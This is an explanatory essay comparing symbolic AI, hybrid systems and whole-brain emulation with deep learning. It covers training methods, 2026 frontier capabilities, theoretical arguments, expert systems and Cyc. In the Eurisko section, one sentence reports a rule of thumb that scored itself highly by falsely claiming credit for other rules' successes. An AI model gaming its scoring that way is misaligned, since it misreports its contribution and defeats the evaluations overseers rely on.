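# Whether symbolic AI, hybrid systems or whole-brain emulation could rival deep learning

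## What deep learning is, what the alternatives are, and what matching it would mean

In deep learning, a computer sets the numbers inside a program by working through data, so nobody has to write the program's rules by hand. Deep learning has dominated artificial intelligence since the early 2010s and produced all of today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Symbolic AI, the older approach, represents knowledge as explicit statements or programs and reasons by applying rules to them. Hybrid systems, also called neurosymbolic, combine the two. Whole-brain emulation is a proposal to copy a biological brain into software.

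Researchers disagree about whether any of these could rival deep learning. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be needed, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also call hybrids the most promising path to systems that reason robustly. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Scientific American that adding a hand-built symbolic element is "probably a mistake". The survey predates the autumn 2026 results described below. Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same words to mean different things.

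### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula. Its basic unit, loosely modelled on a nerve cell, multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a "deep" network has many layers. Weights make up most of a network's parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Before training, the weights are random, so the network's output is noise.

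Training needs a measure of error. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 2.3 if p is 0.1, about 0.7 if p is 0.5, and zero if p is 1. Because the text itself contains the right answers, developers can train on enormous amounts of it without anyone labelling it.

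Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the error down. Calculus gives, for each parameter, the slope of the error: how fast the error would rise if that parameter grew a little. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all these slopes in one backward pass through the layers. Every parameter then moves a small step against its slope:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the step size. For example, a network with a single parameter w might predict y = wx and train on one example, in which x is 2 and the right answer is 6. When w is 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope is −16, so a step size of 0.1 raises w to 2.6. The prediction becomes 5.2 and the squared error drops to 0.64. Training a frontier model makes the same kind of correction to billions of parameters at once, over trillions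 of tokens.

Predicting text teaches a model what people tend to write. To make it better at reaching goals, developers add reinforcement learning, which replaces the known right answer with a reward. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a checker scores each one, perhaps by running tests on a piece of code. Training then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. In its simplest form the update is

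θ ← θ + η(R − b)∇log p(a)

where a is an attempt, p(a) the probability the model gave it, R its reward and b the average reward for that problem. If two attempts in eight pass the tests, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a push of +0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. No person has to show the model how to solve the problem, though somebody has to be able to recognise a solution. That requirement has shaped what frontier models are good at. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and notes that it is harder to apply to something like choosing a new research direction.

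After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed. To use the model as an agent, developers put it inside a loop run by an ordinary program. A person states a goal, and the model outputs text that includes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The program executes the command and adds the result to the model's input text, and the model then produces its next command. The loop continues until the budget runs out or the model outputs a message that the task is finished. Information the agent gathers along the way is stored in the input text or in files it has saved, not in its parameters.

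### Non-learning systems, hybrids and emulated brains

A non-learning system has no parameters fitted to data. It relies on rules that people wrote and on search at run time, trying many possible steps and keeping those that pass a test. A classical planner is a typical example. The user describes a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Another example is the core of Lean, a proof checker that accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from fixed logical rules. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write common sense down as rules, is the best-known attempt at a broad system of this kind.

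Symbolic AI and non-learning AI overlap, but some symbolic programs learn their rules from data. Some famous symbolic programs have also become hybrid systems, which join a trained neural network to a symbolic component. The chess program Stockfish once relied on search and a hand-written formula for judging positions, but according to Scientific American it now combines a neural network with the tree of allowable moves.

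So broad a definition takes in very different machines. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted them into six types, with a notation that shows which part contains or feeds the other:

- Symbolic Neuro symbolic: a network takes in symbols and puts out symbols, as when a translation model turns an English sentence into a French one.
- Symbolic[Neuro]: a symbolic search program calls a network as a subroutine. In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, networks pick out promising moves so that the search can skip the rest.
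- Neuro | Symbolic: a network turns raw input into symbols and a symbolic program reasons over them. Jiayuan Mao's system recognises objects in a picture with a network, then works out by rule whether the rubber object is behind the green one.
- Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro: a symbolic program produces the examples on which a network trains, as in AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for olympiad geometry.
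- Neuro_{Symbolic}: the designer builds logical rules into the network. Logic tensor networks do this by giving each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.
- Neuro[Symbolic]: a network calls a symbolic program in the middle of its own work. The Program-Aided Language model turns a question into Python code, runs the code and puts the result back into words.

A system can fit more than one type. AlphaGeometry, for example, also runs a symbolic deduction engine while it solves a problem. More awkwardly, the first type is ordinary deep learning, because nothing in it applies explicit rules. If it counts as a hybrid, then so does every chatbot, and asking whether hybrids could rival deep learning is meaningless.

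The last type makes it hard to separate hybrids from deep learning. Kautz's current work, as described on the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, gives language models formal reasoning tools, and one of his 2025 papers is titled "Tools Are All You Need". By this standard, an agent that writes a proof, submits it to Lean and repairs the steps that Lean rejects is a hybrid, and so is one that compiles and tests its own code. Frontier models in daily use are therefore often the neural part of a hybrid system, and the dispute between hybrids and deep learning is mostly about how much of the work the symbolic part does or should do.

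A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation need only resemble a brain in a few respects. Building one would require a connectome (a map of the neurons and the synapses between them), the strength and type of each synapse, and equations for how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs.

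Whole-brain emulation would not require training by gradient descent, but it depends on learning as much as deep learning does. Decades of experience set the strengths of an adult brain's synapses, on top of a body plan that evolution shaped, and an emulation would copy the result. It would also need to reproduce plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons through which a brain learns and remembers. Otherwise, it would resemble a patient who can no longer form lasting memories.

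### What frontier models could do in autumn 2026

The standard that these alternatives have to meet rose steeply during 2026, most of all in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many two-variable constraints, in which the value of one variable fixes the value of the other. Under the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where almost all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles where almost none can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that people cared about the conjecture because it implies that, for a whole range of optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation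 method is NP-hard too. Lean certified the proof, apparently before any human had understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper almost unreadable without AI help and its central construction completely new.

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about the functions that govern how prime numbers are distributed. The original version of the hypothesis dates from 1859. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Days later, OpenAI proved that the fewest steps needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows as n to the power 9/4. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, and Volker Strassen found a method with a lower one in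 the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had not expected proving that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

Benchmark scores have followed the same trend. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, up to research level, whose answers a program can check. When it came out in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of them, and scores have risen steeply since.

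The usual measure of AI ability on software tasks is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a twelve-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person twelve hours, though the model may spend much less time on them.

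When Cotra (2026) made her forecasts in January, she put the longest horizon at about five hours and guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By early March, METR already estimated about twelve hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports The Information's reading of that update, which is that models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

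METR's time horizon trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also easier than others. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

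Ordinary work is a harder test than a benchmark. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google measured internally, and found that the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate.

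Frontier models fall furthest short where success is hard to define. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America; models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's capabilities index, tried real tasks from the research institute's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. A rival to deep learning would therefore not have to be good at everything a person does, but it would have to either match frontier models in mathematics and programming, where they are strongest, or do better at open-ended work, where they are weak.

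### Four meanings of "rival"

The easiest standard to meet is scoring as well as a frontier model on one kind of problem. A planner could do this on a formally described logistics puzzle and still be useless for anything its user had not formalised.

Matching deep learning's breadth would require one system that handles the whole range of tasks. The same few models prove theorems, write software and answer questions in ordinary language without being rebuilt for each task. AlphaGo beat a Go grandmaster but could only play Go. A working emulation of a human brain would instead have the breadth of a single person. It would probably have better judgement than a frontier model on open-ended work but know far less mathematics.

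Equal cost covers both building a system and using it. For deep learning, the money goes on chips, electricity and data. Use can also be expensive, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day. Most of the cost of a non-learning system is paying people to write its rules, and the cost of an emulation would include scanning the brain. A hybrid may need less data, which would lower its cost. The example Mao gave Scientific American is a narrow task, answering questions about objects in pictures. She said a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her hybrid matches that with a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth.

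Matching deep learning can also mean being as capable at the same date, which arguments about what is possible in principle tend to leave out. If another approach took until 2045 to match the models of 2026, deep learning would by then be nineteen years further on, unless its progress had stopped. Even a few weeks can matter. Three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own amid rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

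## What theory says about intelligence without learning

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The best-known theoretical case for symbolic AI comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they proposed that a machine needs to be a physical symbol system to be intelligent. Such a system stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and delete expressions. A symbol is a physical pattern, such as a string of bits. An expression can stand for an object, so that the machine's behaviour depends on that object, or for a process, which the machine can then carry out. General-purpose computers come very close to this definition.

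Their hypothesis, published in 1976, is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. The case for AI without learning depends only on the claim of sufficiency.

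Newell and Simon called the hypothesis an empirical generalisation and said they knew no way to prove it by logic. Their evidence was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, played games and imitated how people solve problems, plus the absence of any specific competing account. Deep learning is now such an account, so that absence no longer supports the hypothesis.

Computability theory also suggests that intelligence is possible without learning. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a machine that can carry out any computation once it has the right program. If what a brain does with information is a computation, some program does the same thing. Similarly, a trained network with fixed parameters is a long list of numbers and some arithmetic, so a person who somehow typed in the same numbers would have a program that behaved identically without being trained. A program as capable as a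 frontier model therefore certainly exists, but nobody could type those numbers without training a network first, and the result would not contain readable rules.

### What neural networks can represent

Neural networks have a similar guarantee. The universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved around 1989, covers networks with a single layer of units between input and output. For any continuous function f on a bounded region, and any margin of error ε, there is a network of this kind such that

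|f(x) − Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε

for every x in the region. Here σ is the simple function that each unit applies, wᵢ and bᵢ are the unit's weights and offset, and aᵢ is the weight on its output. With one input, three units of the kind that turns negative values into zero can make a triangular bump, and enough bumps of the right heights will trace any curve. The trouble is the number of bumps. At ten per input, this construction needs ten for one input and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Nor does a theorem of this kind imply that gradient descent will find the right parameters, or that the fit will hold outside the region, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

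There are more specific results for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer that has to answer immediately can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the input is, because it has a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) states that this limits it to a class of problems called TC⁰, if its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Theorists believe that TC⁰ excludes many problems an ordinary program solves quickly, though this was still unproved in August 2026. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether any path connects two points in a graph.

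A transformer can do much more if it writes out intermediate steps, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through the layers:

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| A polynomial number, such as n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

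In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to get that position, finds the machine's last visit there, and reads what it wrote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that simulating t steps of the machine takes t intermediate tokens, but added that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

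### Why expressive power does not settle the question

Both approaches can therefore represent whatever program intelligence requires, and the dispute is about how hard that program is to find. Even on small problems, a program that exists can be very hard to find by training.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories with what transformers actually learned on 19 tasks. Predictions that a task was hard were usually right, but predictions that a task was easy were much less reliable, often because they relied on a hand-built solution that training did not find. The clearest example is parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Theorists have designed transformers that can do this, yet with 65,536 training examples at an input length of eight, five training runs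 got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their own training examples right, little better than guessing. Another task, checking whether a graph contains a given edge, became learnable when the network received feedback on every edge instead of only on the final answer.

A programmer can solve parity with one line of code that starts at 0 and flips the value at every 1. Writing that rule takes far less work than learning it. The gap narrows when a model can work through intermediate steps. When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5, a 2025 model, reason, it solved most of the tasks at lengths up to 128, though binary addition was among the exceptions.

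For most of what people do, nobody knows a one-line rule, and searching for one blindly is hopeless. A program of only about 125 characters is 1,000 bits long, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible programs of that length. Gradient descent can adjust billions of parameters because the slope of the error shows which way to move each one. Ordinary code has no such slope, since changing one character usually breaks the program, and the result gives little sign of whether the change was in the right direction.

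### What a guide to the search is worth

Newell and Simon's second hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by search. In their account, stating a problem means giving a test for recognising a solution and a generator that produces candidates. With b choices at each of d steps, there are b^d paths. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps with ten choices at each, and a computer checks a billion complete paths a second. The table shows the effect of a guide that rules out some of the choices at every step.

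| Choices left at each step | Paths over 20 steps | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no guide) | 10²⁰ | about 3,200 years |
| 5 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | about 26 hours |
| 3 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 3.5 seconds |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |

A computer a thousand times faster would help much less, because without a guide it could search only three steps deeper in the same time. Knowing a halfway point helps a great deal, because it splits the search into two of ten steps each, which together involve 2 × 10¹⁰ paths and take 20 seconds. This is why a mathematician looks for a useful lemma before attempting the whole proof.

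A guide also has to be reliable. If it keeps the right choice 95% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, the solution remains among the options after all 20 steps only 36% of the time. At 99%, the figure is 82%. Longer problems require a much more selective guide. Over 100 steps, keeping three choices at each step leaves 5 × 10⁴⁷ paths, and the guide would have to cut the average to about 1.2 choices per step to reduce the total to 83 million.

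Sometimes the problem itself contains the information needed to guide the search. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a program can compare the equation with the target form, X = something, and remove one difference at a time without ever branching. A better description of a problem can also make search unnecessary. Newell and Simon's example asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement would take an enormous amount of time. But they can't cover the board, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour. Newell and Simon admitted, though, that this may only move the search to a space of possible descriptions, and that how a program might find a good one was largely unexplored.

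When a problem's structure doesn't provide a guide for search, the guide has to come from experience. Newell and Simon reported that chess grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, while programs of the time considered up to a million. They attributed the difference to stored patterns, roughly 50,000 for a master. People can try to write such patterns down, or a network can learn them, as AlphaGo's networks did. A non-learning system is therefore strongest where the problem's structure provides a guide, or where the tree is small enough to search with a crude one.

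### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

Newell and Simon thought brute force had become a much less promising way to play good chess. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM machine that relied on massive search, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) treats that match as one example of a pattern across 70 years of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from a more general method that uses more computation. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers work as though they will always have the same amount. He finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

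In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues against building human knowledge into AI systems by hand, though people often read the essay as an argument for deep learning. He names two methods that seem to "scale arbitrarily" with computing power, search and learning, and says that learning played no big role in the 1997 chess program. He wants researchers to build in only the methods by which a system can discover things for itself. This rules out relying on a large store of hand-written facts, but a non-learning system that relies on search is compatible with the lesson. Sutton later criticised language models too, because they learn from what people have written.

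Sutton's examples support search on its own less strongly than his general statement does. Deep Blue still judged positions with a formula that its engineers had worked out with grandmasters' help. A typical Go position has roughly 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means 3.9 billion sequences instead of 1.5 million. Search became strong enough in Go only once programs had learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech and vision, Sutton's winning methods were statistical and learned from data.

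Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning systems move human ingenuity elsewhere rather than remove it. The image-recognition networks of the time worked well because people had designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the frame. People also chose the architecture, labelled the training images and designed special chips. Where they had built in too little, the networks could fail badly. One mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because stop signs are red. Brooks added that people need far fewer examples, that chips were improving more slowly, and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. He concluded that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including the human work.

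Brooks is right about what should be counted, and his point about data still holds. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, estimate that a person learns language from 10 to 100 million words, while a large language model uses trillions. Brooks's point about human design is weaker. One general architecture, the transformer, now handles text, code and much of vision, so the work of designing it serves a huge range of tasks, whereas hand-written rules usually have to be rewritten for each subject. His objections support building some knowledge into a learning system, which is closer to a case for hybrids, but none of them shows that a system with no learning would need fewer resources.

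### Can neural networks think systematically?

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of machine to explain thought. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". A symbolic system explains why, because it represents the first sentence as a relation with three slots, I(a, b, c), and a system that can build this expression can also build I(b, a, c). A neural network might represent the two sentences with unrelated patterns of activity, so it isn't guaranteed to understand both.

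The claim concerns explanation as well as behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically. In that case, they said, it was merely the hardware on which a symbolic system ran. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied with a way to build slots out of vectors. Give each word a vector and each role a vector, multiply them together and add the results:

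S = ann ⊗ giver + bill ⊗ introduced + claire ⊗ recipient

Here "giver" is the person who makes the introduction, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. If the role vectors are at right angles to each other and have length one, multiplying S by the "giver" vector returns the vector for Ann. The same operations work if Ann and Bill swap roles. But Smolensky had to design this structure, which a symbolic system has from the start.

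Experiments can test whether training produces anything similar. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that they had met the challenge with a small transformer. They trained it on many miniature languages in which made-up words stand for coloured discs or for operations such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same network on 100 new strings from Lake and Baroni's language. It got 51 right whatever the pairing of words and colours, did worse on 24, and failed completely on 25. It had trained on rules that produced two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once. When they trained a version without any rule that repeated something four times, it could not reliably learn such a rule. They expected people to find this easy but did not test any.

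Larger networks appear to handle abstract rules better. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the language model Llama3-70B sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After two examples, the model completed the third correctly 95% of the time. They found a three-part mechanism by copying internal activity from one prompt to another and observing how the answer changed. Early layers convert each token into its role (A or B), middle layers predict the next role, and late layers fetch the token that fills it. Nobody designed this mechanism, which is close to what a symbolic program does with variables.

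Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of task to find out where such mechanisms come from. They swapped the internal patterns for A and B and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. It almost never switched after training on 200 examples and always switched after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it switched 5% of the time when the training data contained two rules and 95% of the time when it contained ten. Removing features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols made little difference, and even plain layered networks without attention showed the same signs of symbolic mechanisms.

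This suggests an explanation for the failures that Goodale and Mascarenhas found. A network can rely on shortcuts when its training data is narrow, but sufficiently varied data makes a general rule the easier solution. In a 2025 study of images, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unfamiliar combinations of familiar properties. More data of the same kind did not solve this, but more varied data helped. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake and Webb, conclude that modern networks perform nearly as well as people on the same tests, though small changes in wording can still disrupt their performance.

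The 1988 argument has failed as a prediction about what networks can do, because a system that could not recombine familiar parts in new ways could not have written the long proofs that Lean accepted in autumn 2026. Fodor and Pylyshyn also asked for an explanation of why human thought is systematic. That question is still open, since a mechanism that depends on the training data does not guarantee systematic thought. They could also say that Llama's mechanism is a symbolic system running on a network. That may be true, but it would be odd to count it as a success for symbolic AI as a way of building systems, because training produced the symbols.

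Symbolic rules keep the advantage that they can apply to inputs of any size. A program that repeats its input n times works for every n. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), d'Avila Garcez, who favours hybrids, makes the same point about logic. If someone extracts from a network that has learned to compare sizes the rule that when A is bigger than B, and B bigger than C, A must be bigger than C, that rule applies to any number of objects, however few the network saw. He concedes that extracting such rules from a large language model is daunting and may be impossible. A language model that writes and runs a program gets some of the same benefit without anyone having to look inside the network.

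### Knowledge that people cannot state

The main theoretical objection to writing rules by hand is the argument from tacit knowledge, which holds that people cannot write what they know into a program if they cannot state it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was cycling. A rider who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve that depends on the bicycle's speed and angle. Hardly any cyclist could give the formula for that curve, and learning it would not teach anybody to ride.

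The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar argument against AI from the 1960s onwards. He added that even a rule people can state depends on judgement about when to apply it. For example, drivers stop at a red light unless a police officer waves them through, but they should still stop if the officer is waving at somebody else. Each exception needs another rule, with exceptions of its own. Dreyfus thought that experts see what a situation calls for because they have been in many like it, not because they work through such rules.

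The history of vision research fits this argument well. People recognise a face instantly without being able to say how. Researchers spent decades writing programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Sutton notes that the field has since replaced those methods with networks that learn from images. In 1976, Newell and Simon conceded that programs that had to see, hear or move around were far below human level.

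Tacit knowledge is an obstacle only if a system has to get its ability from what people can say. Kasparov could not have written down everything behind his judgement of a chess position, but Deep Blue did not need to copy that judgement. It could find good moves by search because the rules of chess are exact and a program can recognise checkmate. Where a program can test its own answers with little computation, it may not need people's tacit knowledge.

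Polanyi and Dreyfus identified a limit on people's ability to write rules. Their argument does not show that unspoken knowledge is impossible to write down in any form. A trained network's parameters completely describe how it recognises a face, although a person could not have written them and cannot easily read them. Polanyi and Dreyfus also could not say how much of ordinary knowledge lies beyond this limit, or how much useful knowledge people could write down if they spent decades trying, as the builders of Cyc did.

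## Cyc and expert systems: attempts to write knowledge by hand

### How expert systems worked

Expert systems, which became a business in the early 1980s, were the first large attempt to turn what specialists know into rules for a program. An expert system has a knowledge base of if-then rules, which programmers write after interviewing specialists, and an inference engine, a general program that applies the rules to a case. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. A simplified chain of rules in its style is:

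1. If the bacterium grows only without oxygen, it is anaerobic.
2. If it is anaerobic, rod-shaped and gram-negative (it loses a certain purple dye), it is probably Bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.6.
3. If it is Bacteroides, clindamycin is a suitable drug.

The engine works backwards. To determine whether clindamycin is suitable, it must first determine whether the bacterium is Bacteroides, so it checks rule 2 and then rule 1. It prompts the doctor only for facts that no rule supplies, such as the bacterium's shape. If another rule also points to Bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.7, because the infection began in the gut, the engine combines the two certainties as 0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88. The doctor can see the rule behind each question.

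In a blind test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those from each of five Stanford faculty members. Hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care, partly because a consultation could require half an hour of typing.

From 1980 the Digital Equipment Corporation used the expert system XCON daily to check that each computer order included the right cables, cabinets and power supplies, which saved an estimated $40 million a year. But XCON grew from under a thousand rules to more than 10,000, and new products forced engineers to change about half of them every year. Changing one rule can affect when others apply, and 10,000 rules form about 50 million pairs that could interact.

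Expert systems were also brittle. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles, because he had told it about reddish spots and it had no rule that cars don't catch diseases. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named brittleness and the labour of entering knowledge as the main limits on large software. Writing human knowledge into a program as rules is slow and expensive, a problem researchers call the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

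### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, came to believe that programs needed common sense after two of his own stopped producing new ideas. The fullest history of his work is Liu's *Cyc*, a critical 2025 essay based on archives, Lenat's talks, news reports and old forum posts.

AM, the Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project of 1976. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. It scored each task on its list by how worthwhile it looked, and always did the highest-scoring one. If it found very few examples of a concept, for instance, one rule added the task of trying a broader concept. AM arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then it moved on to trivial arithmetic and stopped when no remaining task scored highly enough. Whenever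 Lenat added rules, AM made a few more discoveries before they dried up again.

Eurisko, AM's successor, could also change its own rules of thumb. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a game of space battles. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, but Eurisko's winning fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Eurisko won again in 1982, after the tournament's rules had changed. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win, since he had gone through the results every morning, deleting bad rules of thumb and adding good ones. One very bad rule earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of other rules' successes. Like AM, Eurisko eventually stopped finding useful new ideas.

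Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from an enormous store of everyday knowledge, so a program would need the same store. A less hopeful explanation also fits his programs' results. Much of the judgement may have been Lenat's own, and the discoveries may have stopped when he stopped supplying it. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, because he never published the code.

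### How Cyc stores and uses knowledge

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at an industry research consortium in Texas. His team planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993. Most articles were one paragraph long, and encoding a paragraph took one person about a day, so the team expected to need 150 person-years.

The team soon decided that it was encoding the wrong knowledge, because encyclopedias leave out what every reader already knows. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump, while half a table is not a table. To find these facts, Cyc's staff read ordinary text and looked for what the writer took for granted. If a sentence says that someone led a horse into a barn while "its head" was wet, the reader has to know that horses have heads and barns do not to tell that "its" refers to the horse.

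Staff then wrote each fact in CycL, a logical language. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the rule that people love their children:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

One rule in the program is that if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. The program assumes the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. The person is the daughter's parent, so the person loves her. A first step is an important achievement, seeing someone you love achieve something makes you happy, and happy people smile. The person must therefore be smiling, which contradicts the assumption, so the program answers yes and can print the steps as its explanation.

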